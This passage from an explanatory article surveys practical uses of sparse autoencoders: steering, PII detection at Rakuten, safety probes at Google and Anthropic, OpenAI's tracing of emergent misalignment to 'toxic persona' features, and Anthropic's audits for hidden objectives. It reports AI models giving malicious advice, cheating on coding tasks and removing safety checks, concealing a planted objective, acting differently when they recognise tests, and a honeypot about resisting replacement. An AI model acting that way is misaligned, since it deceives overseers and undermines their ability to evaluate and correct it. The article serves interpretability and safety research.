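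Steering with two or eight features was not much better than steering with one. Fluency and relevance rose slightly, but the model mentioned the tower a little less often. Louapre thinks this is mainly because the features were redundant. Those at layers 15 and 19, for example, shared several of their top activating passages, so turning up the second mostly repeated the first one's effect. The scores were also very noisy, and the search may have missed a better combination.

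The system prompt won largely because the model was trained to follow instructions. With a prompt, it can mention the tower where it fits and write the rest of the answer normally, whereas a clamp pushes every token in the same direction, even where the tower is irrelevant. The test also rewards relevance, so many of Golden Gate Claude's replies in the original demo would have scored badly. Louapre noticed that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower only to satisfy the instruction. Steering may still be the better choice for someone who wants a model that behaves obsessively.

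### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had also done worse than a simpler method at detection, and that their team would give SAE research lower priority. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary activation probe was nearly perfect. SAE probes limited to a few features did almost as well on familiar data but worse on the new jailbreaks, although the team had expected a few clean concepts to generalise better. The decision also rested on AxBench, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, and known defects such as absorption. The team considered successes like Sieve niche or contrived, but still valued SAEs for exploration and later released Gemma Scope 2. Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might lose such a test,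 because a probe with good labelled data leaves little room for improvement. In his view, interpretability is mostly valuable where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem, such as telling a model that gives its own view of the correct answer from one that gives the answer its user believes. The team accepted that it could have chosen better tasks, but replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice and that SAEs should at least have come close if they had found the right concepts.

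## October 2025: detecting personal data at Rakuten

Feature activations can also be used in a detector, which avoids the side effects of steering because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. In 2025, Rakuten began using such a detector to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Staff from Goodfire and Rakuten published the results that October in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire calls the system the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. The detector worked well, but a much smaller fine-tuned model did at least as well in the same tests.

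### The task

Rakuten wanted to keep customers' personally identifiable information (PII) from reaching the companies that supply its language models. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story on its website, lists names, addresses, phone numbers and emails as the data to filter out. Messages arrive in English and Japanese. The detector labels every token, so Rakuten can remove an address and still pass on the rest of the message. Bissell told Latent Space that researchers often simplify this task to detecting whether a sentence contains any PII. He also said that the way Japanese text splits into tokens had caused many bugs.

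Every message passes through the detector, so it has to be fast and inexpensive to run. It also has to miss as little personal data as possible, because missed data, such as a customer's address, goes to another company, while a false alarm only removes a few harmless words.

For privacy reasons, Rakuten also could not use real customers' PII for training, so Goodfire trained the detector on synthetic messages from a language model. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data, and its engineers could not predict how real messages would differ from the synthetic ones.

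### From message to label

The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the customer's message alongside the separate model that answers it. Goodfire calls Llama a sidecar, and it generates no text. Rakuten needs a separate model because a probe inside a supplier's model would find the address only after Rakuten had sent it.

The program first splits a message into chunks of at most 128 tokens. In the tests, neighbouring chunks shared 32 tokens. Activation vectors tend to increase in magnitude as the context gets longer, which can make a probe less reliable. Short chunks limit this effect.

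Llama then processes each chunk, and the program takes the residual stream h at the end of layer 12. For each token, h has 4,096 numbers. The SAE's encoder turns them into the activations z of 32,768 features, eight times as many, and a classifier uses these to choose a label:

z = BatchTopK(W_enc h)

label = classifier(z)

The possible labels are name, address, phone number, email and none. The detector doesn't use the decoder because it doesn't need to reconstruct the activations.

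BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features over many tokens instead of at each one, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. When running the trained SAE, Goodfire applied the limit to one sequence at a time, so the rest of the text can affect whether a weak feature stays active at a token. Goodfire trained the SAE on a mixture of unlabeled English and Japanese web text.

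The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training data.

The SAE adds less than 2% to the computation of a full pass through Llama. Its encoder needs about 2 × 4,096 × 32,768, or 270 million, arithmetic operations per token, while a full pass through the 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion. The detector does not need Llama's 20 layers after layer 12.

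Goodfire compared this SAE probe with several alternatives that it trained for the same task:

- An activation probe used the 4,096 raw numbers. Its classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- Two attention probes learned how much weight to give each token in the text. One used raw activations and the other used SAE features.
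- DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, labelled the tokens directly after fine-tuning.

### What counts as a match

Goodfire counted whole items, such as a complete address, and focused on recall, the share of real items that a detector finds. It used two definitions of success. An exact match requires the detector to mark all of the item's tokens and no others, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of the item's tokens as PII of any kind. The table applies both definitions to a ten-token address.

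| Tokens marked | Exact match | Partial match | Address tokens left in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| All ten and the next word | No | Yes | 0 |
| Nine | No | Yes | 1 |
| Five | No | Yes | 5 |
| Four | No | No | 6 |

Neither definition measures exactly how much personal data gets through. Under exact match, removing the whole address plus one extra word counts as a failure. Under partial match, a result can count as correct even if it leaves half the address in the message, which might include the house number. Partial match also ignores the type of PII, so an address labelled as a phone number counts as correct. That is reasonable for Rakuten's purpose, since the program would remove it either way.

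### Results on synthetic and real messages

Goodfire used three test sets. The first came from the same source as the training data. The second mixed in synthetic examples that were closer to production data in format and in how often each type of PII appeared. The third consisted of real messages from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length.

The SAE probe had higher recall than the activation probe and both attention probes, and its recall held up considerably better on real messages. The difference was largest with the activation probe. The attention probes did better on real messages than the activation probe, but still did worse than the SAE probe after Goodfire had tried many settings and several designs.

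Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with large language models that it prompted to find the PII. Here it reported F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of the detector's findings that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama 3.1 8B, the model that supplies the probe's activations. Larger models performed about as well as the probe, but Goodfire estimated that the probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1.

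F1 gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, so Rakuten cannot work out from a score of 96% how much data will leak. A detector with 93% recall and 99% precision has an F1 of about 96% and misses 7% of the items. One with 99% recall and 93% precision has the same F1 but misses only 1%.

The gap between 51% and 96% is a good argument for reading a small model's activations, but it is weak evidence about SAEs. Unlike the prompted model, the SAE probe had learned from labelled examples. The prompted model may also have had no training in following instructions, which would help explain its low score. Goodfire says it prompted "the exact same model", and its appendix indicates that the main SAE was for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks that training.

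The cost figures are not specific to SAEs either. Goodfire acknowledges that activation probes save the same amount because they run on the same small model.

### The smaller fine-tuned model

DeBERTa matched the SAE probe on exact match and beat it on partial match. For a company choosing a detector, that result is at least as important as the SAE probe beating other probes. DeBERTa was also handicapped by synthetic training data, and it needed neither an SAE nor an 8-billion-parameter sidecar.

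DeBERTa's lead on partial match means that the SAE probe made more of the most serious errors, leaving more items mostly or entirely in the message. A detector fails on partial match when it marks less than half of an item. Every exact match is also a partial match, so two detectors with equal exact-match recall can differ on partial match only in the items they didn't match exactly.

Goodfire reports this result openly and agrees that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It is less careful in its customer story, where it claims "best-in-class recall". That is true among the probes, but not for partial match once DeBERTa is included. The story also gives the cost saving as 15 to 500 times, while the research post gives 10 to 500. The discrepancy is small, but both figures leave out DeBERTa, the most relevant competitor, which as a smaller model would normally be cheaper to run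 as well.

Goodfire's main argument for probes is that they make it easier for a company to start detecting something new. A company using a fine-tuned model would have to train it further, which may make it worse at its existing task, or run another model beside it. If a sidecar is already running, engineers can train another small probe on the same activations, which adds almost nothing to the running cost and doesn't affect the existing probes.

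This argument becomes stronger as the number of detectors grows. If each fine-tuned model has 400 million parameters, a company could run about 20 of them with the compute needed for one full pass through Llama 3.1 8B, so the sidecar would save compute only if the company needed more detectors than that. Activation probes offer the same flexibility, so this is more an argument for the sidecar than for the SAE.

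Newer models may also weaken the argument. In May 2026, Fastino Labs (2026) released GLiNER2-PII, a 300-million-parameter detector that takes the list of PII types as part of its input, so a customer can change the list without retraining. The company claims support for 42 types in seven languages. If these vendor claims hold, a small dedicated model can also be flexible.

The specific advantage of SAEs is that engineers can read the labels of the features a probe relies on. This is attractive when training on synthetic messages, because the probe might learn that PII usually follows a stock phrase that the message-writing model overused. Feature labels could expose the mistake before the probe missed PII in real customers' messages. Goodfire said it found the features very interpretable in its first investigations, but it did not publish them.

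Goodfire's published comparison also lacks a baseline from conventional PII software. Email addresses and many phone numbers follow regular formats, so a program can find them by matching patterns, but names and postal addresses are harder to find. Results can vary widely between tools. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested PII detection on 1,773 scanned documents. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, while Microsoft's Azure cloud service found 70%. Ready-made tools might not have met Rakuten's needs, but a combination of pattern matching for regular formats and a small model for names and addresses would have been a useful comparison.

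### Why SAE features may have helped

The SAE probe's advantage over activation probes surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found the opposite. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reported in 2025 that SAE features rarely improved on raw activations, and Google DeepMind's team had found that they transferred less well to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference:

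- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes that earlier studies tested.
- Goodfire's dictionary was only 8 times as large as the activation vector, while most earlier studies used a factor of 32. A larger dictionary splits concepts into narrower features, which may not transfer well when labelled examples are few.
- The Rakuten detector labels each token in its position. The earlier studies classified whole prompts from each feature's maximum, which discards the position.
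- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The earlier studies used only English.

Goodfire's results by language give some support to the Japanese explanation. On synthetic data from the same source as the training data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. On this evidence, a company with only English-speaking customers would have little reason to add an SAE.

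The same results suggest that the other explanations are incomplete. The SAE probes had an advantage in two of the three settings before any shift to real messages. Goodfire used an SAE with a factor of 32 for the Japanese test, and the SAE probe still did better, so a small dictionary is not essential. But that test also used a different version of Llama and a slightly different type of SAE, so it is hard to compare with the others.

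Deng later attributed the Rakuten result to noise in the data. She told Latent Space that Goodfire had not seen the same benefit with good datasets. By her account, the Rakuten result was an exception for the company. Her account fits the earlier studies better than the October post alone does.

Goodfire had tested the effect of noise by mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the training examples. SAE probes generally did better than activation probes with this noise, even in English. But the errors only swapped one type of PII for another, for example by labelling a name as a phone number. Goodfire did not simulate annotators overlooking PII, although missed PII is the error that worries Rakuten most.

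The choice of classifier may also have favoured SAE features. A decision tree checks one number at a time, which suits SAE features because a single feature may respond to, for example, street names. Raw activations spread such a concept over many of the 4,096 numbers, so a tree needs many checks to approximate what a linear probe could compute in one step. Goodfire tried logistic regression, a linear method, but found that XGBoost worked better on raw activations.

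Goodfire partly addressed this problem by also testing a random forest on raw activations, so that both methods used the same type of classifier. SAE features may still have an advantage in that comparison if they are easier for trees to use. The attention probe on SAE features also had lower recall than the random forest, so the features alone cannot explain the result.

Neither kind of probe can be assumed to work on unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy model in which training covers some pairs of underlying variables but leaves out another pair. An SAE's encoder failed to recover the missing combination even when its training included the correct variables, and linear probes could also fail on new combinations. Synthetic messages will lack some of the combinations that customers write, so the test on real messages matters more than the other two.

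That test is also the hardest to check. The messages contain customers' private data, so Rakuten has good reason not to release them, and nobody outside the two companies can repeat the experiment. Goodfire sells this kind of work and chose how to present the results, but it reported that a strong baseline beat its own product on one measure, which makes the rest of the comparison more credible.

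### Whether the system still runs

Deng gave the clearest later evidence that Rakuten uses the detector in a February 2026 interview, when she said that it had been in place for a few months and processed all of Rakuten's user queries every day. The companies were also starting to explore work on training and customising models.

The two companies developed the detector on Ember, but it could have kept running after that platform was retired. Goodfire describes it as a custom system, and a sidecar, an SAE and a random forest can run without a public API. In July 2026, *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on software for serving language models, cited the Rakuten system as deployed, but its source was Goodfire's own post. Neither company appears to have confirmed since February that the detector is still running.

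### What Google and Anthropic use

Google and Anthropic also monitor their products with probes, but the probes they have described use raw activations rather than SAE features. Both companies run the models they monitor, so their probes can use activations the model has already computed and don't need a sidecar.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Four members of the Google DeepMind team, including Neel Nanda, had also worked on the March 2025 report critical of SAEs.

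The team's main difficulty, as at Rakuten, was that real inputs differed from the training data. Google trained its probes mostly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The probe the team selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of those attacks.

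This probe had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. This error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, whereas Rakuten cares most about misses. When the probe passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

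Anthropic uses a similar combination to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

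final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which recorded its decisions without applying them to users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In separate tests, people spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

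Anthropic's probe shows one practical disadvantage of SAEs. The probe reads every layer of Claude, and it performed worse when the team used fewer. An SAE usually covers one layer, so an equivalent SAE probe would need a separate SAE for each. By the team's arithmetic, a linear probe on 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. The encoder of Rakuten's single SAE needs about 700 times as many. That is little computation compared with running a whole sidecar, but a lot compared with running a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues mention classifiers built on SAE features only as related work.

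Rakuten's sidecar can stay the same when the company changes the model that answers its customers, so the detector does not need retraining each time. A probe on the main model lacks this advantage because it depends on that model's activations, which an update can change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this problem. DeBERTa also runs separately, so it has the same advantage.

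Researchers are still developing monitors based on SAEs. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features to check text for harmful content as a model produces it, without labels for individual tokens. Rakuten could get such labels more easily, because a language model can generate any number of fake addresses with exact labels. On a version of Qwen3-8B with no safety-specific fine-tuning, *NExT-Guard* reached an F1 of 80% to 85% on three datasets. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by about 20 percentage points.

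## June to December 2025: OpenAI traces misaligned behaviour to features

In June 2025, OpenAI used an SAE to investigate why training a model on bad answers in one narrow field could make it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers had already found this behaviour, but its cause was unclear. This made the problem harder than Rakuten's, where Goodfire knew exactly what the detector had to find. OpenAI traced much of the change to a small set of features, and refined its method later in the year.

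### Emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect extends beyond code. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and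 counterfeiting, whereas the original model started with freelance work.

The team tested each model on 44 open-ended prompts and had another model judge the answers. The misalignment score was the share of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the sets of incorrect answers raised this score, and subtle errors raised it slightly more than obvious ones. Training on correct answers did not raise it.

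Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A numerical reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the team suspected that training was strengthening something already present in the model. The misaligned models' written reasoning also suggested this, since it sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

### Comparing the model before and after

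OpenAI used model diffing to look for the change inside the model that links bad car advice to general malice, because the two have little in common.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used only text from the model's original training, guessing that the important features form at that stage. They then ran the 44 prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed:

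Δ_i = mean f_i(x) after fine-tuning − mean f_i(x) before

The team then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, at a strength of 0.4 times the length of a typical activation vector. This is close to the strength that worked best for the Eiffel Tower Llama. They tuned the strength for the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and kept the ten that then caused the most. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with these features reduced their misalignment.

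The table lists some of the features, numbered by how much they rose.

| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of someone speaking sarcastically |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
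| #249, understatement | Stories that play down something important |

### The misaligned persona feature

Feature #10 caused the most misalignment. The paper calls it the toxic persona feature, and the summary calls it the misaligned persona feature. A persona here is a consistent character that the model can imitate. The passages that activated #10 most included a transcript of German airmen laughing about their attacks in the Second World War and a villain's speech from fan fiction. In chats, it activated on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. These jailbreaks activated it more than harmless prompts did 96% of the time, and more than other jailbreaks did 93% of the time.

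The team also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen such a feature. When they turned up #10 in the original model, the model got better at predicting the incorrect answers in every advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the sets of correct answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's prediction error by making it imitate a disreputable character. That character also behaves badly in other ways, which would explain why the misaligned behaviour spreads.

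This account is plausible, but #10 explains only part of the misalignment. Strengthening #10 made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas strengthening #31 did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. Suppressing #10 removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also describes steering as a blunt instrument, since some steered answers were incoherent or ended abruptly.

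### Detecting misaligned models

The rise in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the team's synthetic datasets. This result probably overstates how well the feature distinguishes them, because the team had chosen it using nine of the same misaligned models.

In two harder tests, feature #10 rose even though the misalignment score was 0%. In the first, #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad. The score rose only once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. In the second, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tasks, and further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. In both cases, a developer watching #10 would have had a warning that the main test did not give.

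Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written mathematics, code and general answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, which were often close to incoherent. Feature #10 was not very active in these models, so it did not reveal the misalignment. The team thinks this is a separate phenomenon, but a developer would want to know about it too.

This work started from a known behaviour and prompts that revealed it. To make the search more realistic, the team also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. Feature #10 came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor reading the labels of those 100 features could plausibly have noticed them, but the team still needed the original prompts to show that the features caused misalignment.

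### Repairing the model

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, although the model retrained this way remained more likely to write insecure code. Some bad behaviours that the main score does not cover had not fully disappeared after 180 training steps.

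This repair does not require an SAE, but the features helped to check it. Feature #10 fell during the health training without returning to its original level, so a developer who looked only at the score of 0.5% might have thought the repair was more complete than it was.

### Features that fell

The June ranking covered only increases in activation. In December, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Several responded to advice, explanations or answers to questions, which are typical of a helpful assistant.

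The feature that fell most, #-1, responds to explanatory and consumer-advice text. In a chat, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

Turning these assistant features down in the original model caused little misalignment, even though turning them up in a misaligned model suppressed it. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive the bad behaviour and the assistant features protect against it. Feature #-1 also makes answers clear, neutral and practical. The post reports no test of whether the bad advice became correct, so the steered model might give the same wrong advice about cars in a more professional tone.

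### Latent attribution

Ranking features by how much they changed requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared, and it can put features at the top that don't affect the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addressed both weaknesses by estimating how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

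They begin with a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one. Let L be the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, so a lower L means a more likely answer. To measure feature i's contribution directly, a researcher would reset the stream to its average position x̄ along the direction d_i and see how much L rises. Doing this for two million features would require two million runs of the model. A first-order approximation gives all the estimates from a single gradient g, the rate at which L changes as x changes:

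contribution_i = −(g·d_i) × ((x − x̄)·d_i)

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the stream is from its average along that direction. The researchers average the product over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the good answer's result from the bad answer's. Because both answers follow the same prompt, x is the same in both calculations and only the gradient differs.

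Suppose there are two features, A and B, and one token. The values here are invented.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from average, (x − x̄)·d | 3 | 10 |
| Gradient for the bad answer, g·d | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for the good answer, g·d | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Contribution to the bad answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the good answer | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0 |

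Resetting feature A would lower the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by a factor of about e^0.9, or 2.5. Feature B is much further from its average than A, but it makes both answers slightly more likely, so it does not explain why the model chose the bad one. B might represent the topic of the question. If fine-tuning had raised B more than A, the June method would have ranked B higher.

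Goodfire's chat preview had used the gradient alone. Multiplying the gradient by the activation favours features that influenced the answer over those that only could have. The approximation can be inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between the average position and the actual one, so the researchers again checked the top features by steering.

Their first case study examined a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers to find the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution, and compared these with the 100 features whose activation differed most from that of an aligned model. More of the features chosen by attribution than by activation could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly validated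 a simulated user's beliefs, and had the same outcome.

The same feature topped the attribution ranking in both studies. It responds to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Few researchers would have looked for a shared cause, because flattering a user and plotting crimes seem to have little in common. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say whether ranking by activation had missed this feature, but they do show that attribution finds more features that affect the behaviour in a list of the same length.

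### Replication on open models

A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program had independently reached similar results. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Both models have open weights, and the project's SAEs, with 131,072 features each, are public, whereas OpenAI's experiments used a closed model.

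The project first computed a contrastive vector by subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's at the last token before the answer. It then found the 200 features whose directions were most similar to this vector. In Llama, these included features for toxic speech, manipulation and jailbreaks in which the model plays an evil character. In Qwen, they included features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

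Removing ten hand-picked features at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers in both models without making them incoherent, though some misalignment remained. In a follow-up, three training runs per model shared 145 of their top 200 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen, so the list does not depend much on chance.

In Llama, the activations of these features also rose after training on good medical advice, although usually by less, so a detector that flagged any rise would also flag harmless fine-tuning. The post suggests, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses such features and that any further training slightly reverses this.

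The project also found that SAEs trained only on ordinary text revealed fewer relevant features than those trained on chats. OpenAI had trained its SAE only on ordinary text but still found the features it needed, perhaps because that SAE was about 16 times as large.

### Would a contrastive vector have been enough?

Misaligned behaviour can probably be controlled without a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a contrastive vector from a misaligned model's bad and good answers. Adding the vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives figures from that study. Vectors from models trained on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction) in nearly all layers. Removing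 one vector at every layer reduced a model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%.

These results came from other models, so they do not show whether a contrastive vector in GPT-4o would have matched feature #10. But the replication suggests that it would have combined many features. Of the ten features highlighted in each open model, the closest had a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the contrastive vector, so it accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

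The SAE divided the change into parts that people could name. A contrastive vector can control a behaviour without explaining it, and it may include differences unrelated to misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds such a vector from 50 pairs of answers and warns that it may also capture their content or style. With separate features, OpenAI could see that different training data had strengthened different ones. For example, obviously wrong advice activated sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated the understatement feature.

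Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they give no figures. In their own results, the misaligned o3-mini models sometimes named their bad personas in their written reasoning, so anyone with access to that reasoning could find the main idea more easily than with an SAE. GPT-4o does not write out its reasoning in this way, so the SAE was more valuable for that model.

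The December post also leaves the comparison between SAE features and contrastive vectors unsettled, because it does not test a contrastive vector. A researcher could compute one from the same pairs of good and bad answers that latent attribution requires. The attribution formula uses only the features' directions, not the encoder, so the SAE serves mainly as a list of two million directions to check.

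### Effect on OpenAI's releases

The June experiments did not change a released model. OpenAI had deliberately trained most of the misaligned models for research. It proposed using the features to build an early-warning system for training. The team acknowledged that its case was relatively easy because the behaviour was known and the fine-tuning was brief. Models normally go through much longer and more varied training before release, which may change their activations too much for a standard SAE. The December post does not identify the model that validated its users too readily.

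Anthropic began using a similar comparison in its release audits in September 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, its public case for the model's safety relied on other evidence. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports behavioural tests, evaluations by outside groups and a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which monitors judged the model's written reasoning. That section cites no SAE features, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model does not mention SAEs. OpenAI may still use SAEs internally.

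The system card also shows why such evidence would be useful. Astra can control its written reasoning much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed users' instructions about the form or content of that reasoning 60.9% of the time at a medium length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Both changes make it harder to judge a model by what it writes. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including methods based on activation monitoring, but does not specify SAEs.

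OpenAI is also training models to be easier to interpret from the start, which *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes as a complement to analysing ordinary models afterwards. For simple behaviours, the method produces small circuits that people can follow, but OpenAI says it is still far from explaining the complex behaviour of its most powerful models.

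## September 2025: features in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic used features to look for problems in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it, whereas OpenAI had studied misaligned models that its researchers had mostly created on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls the audit the first of its kind on a frontier model's internals, to Anthropic's knowledge. The main worry was that the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Features helped the researchers investigate this, but contrastive vectors made from single pairs of prompts worked about as well.

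### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic had practiced this kind of audit six months earlier. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a blind auditing game in which Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, even where those scores differed from what people want. The team taught the model about 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to conceal its objective when asked.

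Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and did not find it.

SAEs revealed features that were active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even during harmless conversations. Some methods without SAEs also worked. The model had learned to conceal the objective in the assistant's replies, but sometimes revealed it when researchers had it write the user's next message.

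The game showed that auditors with enough access can find a planted objective, but it is a poor test of SAEs. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so SAEs alone cannot explain their success. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search". Auditors of a real model are unlikely to find documents that describe its flaw.

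An open version of the model gave a slightly better idea of what an SAE can contribute. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and examined it with Goodfire's SAE. One of the 20 features with the highest total activation on the assistant token, feature 30277, activated when the model exploited a bias, both when it added needless decimal places and when it recommended a film. The feature also activated on the training documents that described the biases.

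In the original Llama, however, feature 30277 responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on a label based on that text would have had little reason to suspect the feature. The team did not run a new auditing game and was unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective. But the simpler methods did worse on the replica than in the original game. Asking the model to complete a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never did so on the replica.

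Sheshadri and colleagues write that methods from the game informed Anthropic's later audits of production models.

### Why recognising a test matters

Many of Anthropic's alignment tests are honeypots, which give the model a chance to do something wrong, often for its own benefit. For example, a model might learn from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that it could prevent this by falsifying a sales record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that such scenarios looked like tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed this awareness about 13% of the time in one set of automated tests, much more than earlier models.

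Models that say they are being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful. If they behave well because they have recognised the test, the results may underestimate how often they would cause harm in real use. Researchers could discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but this would miss any in which it recognised the test without saying so.

Anthropic's researchers therefore asked whether unstated awareness affected the model's behaviour, and what the model would do without it. The first question is hard to answer from transcripts, because the model writes nothing about such awareness.

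### Features that rose during training

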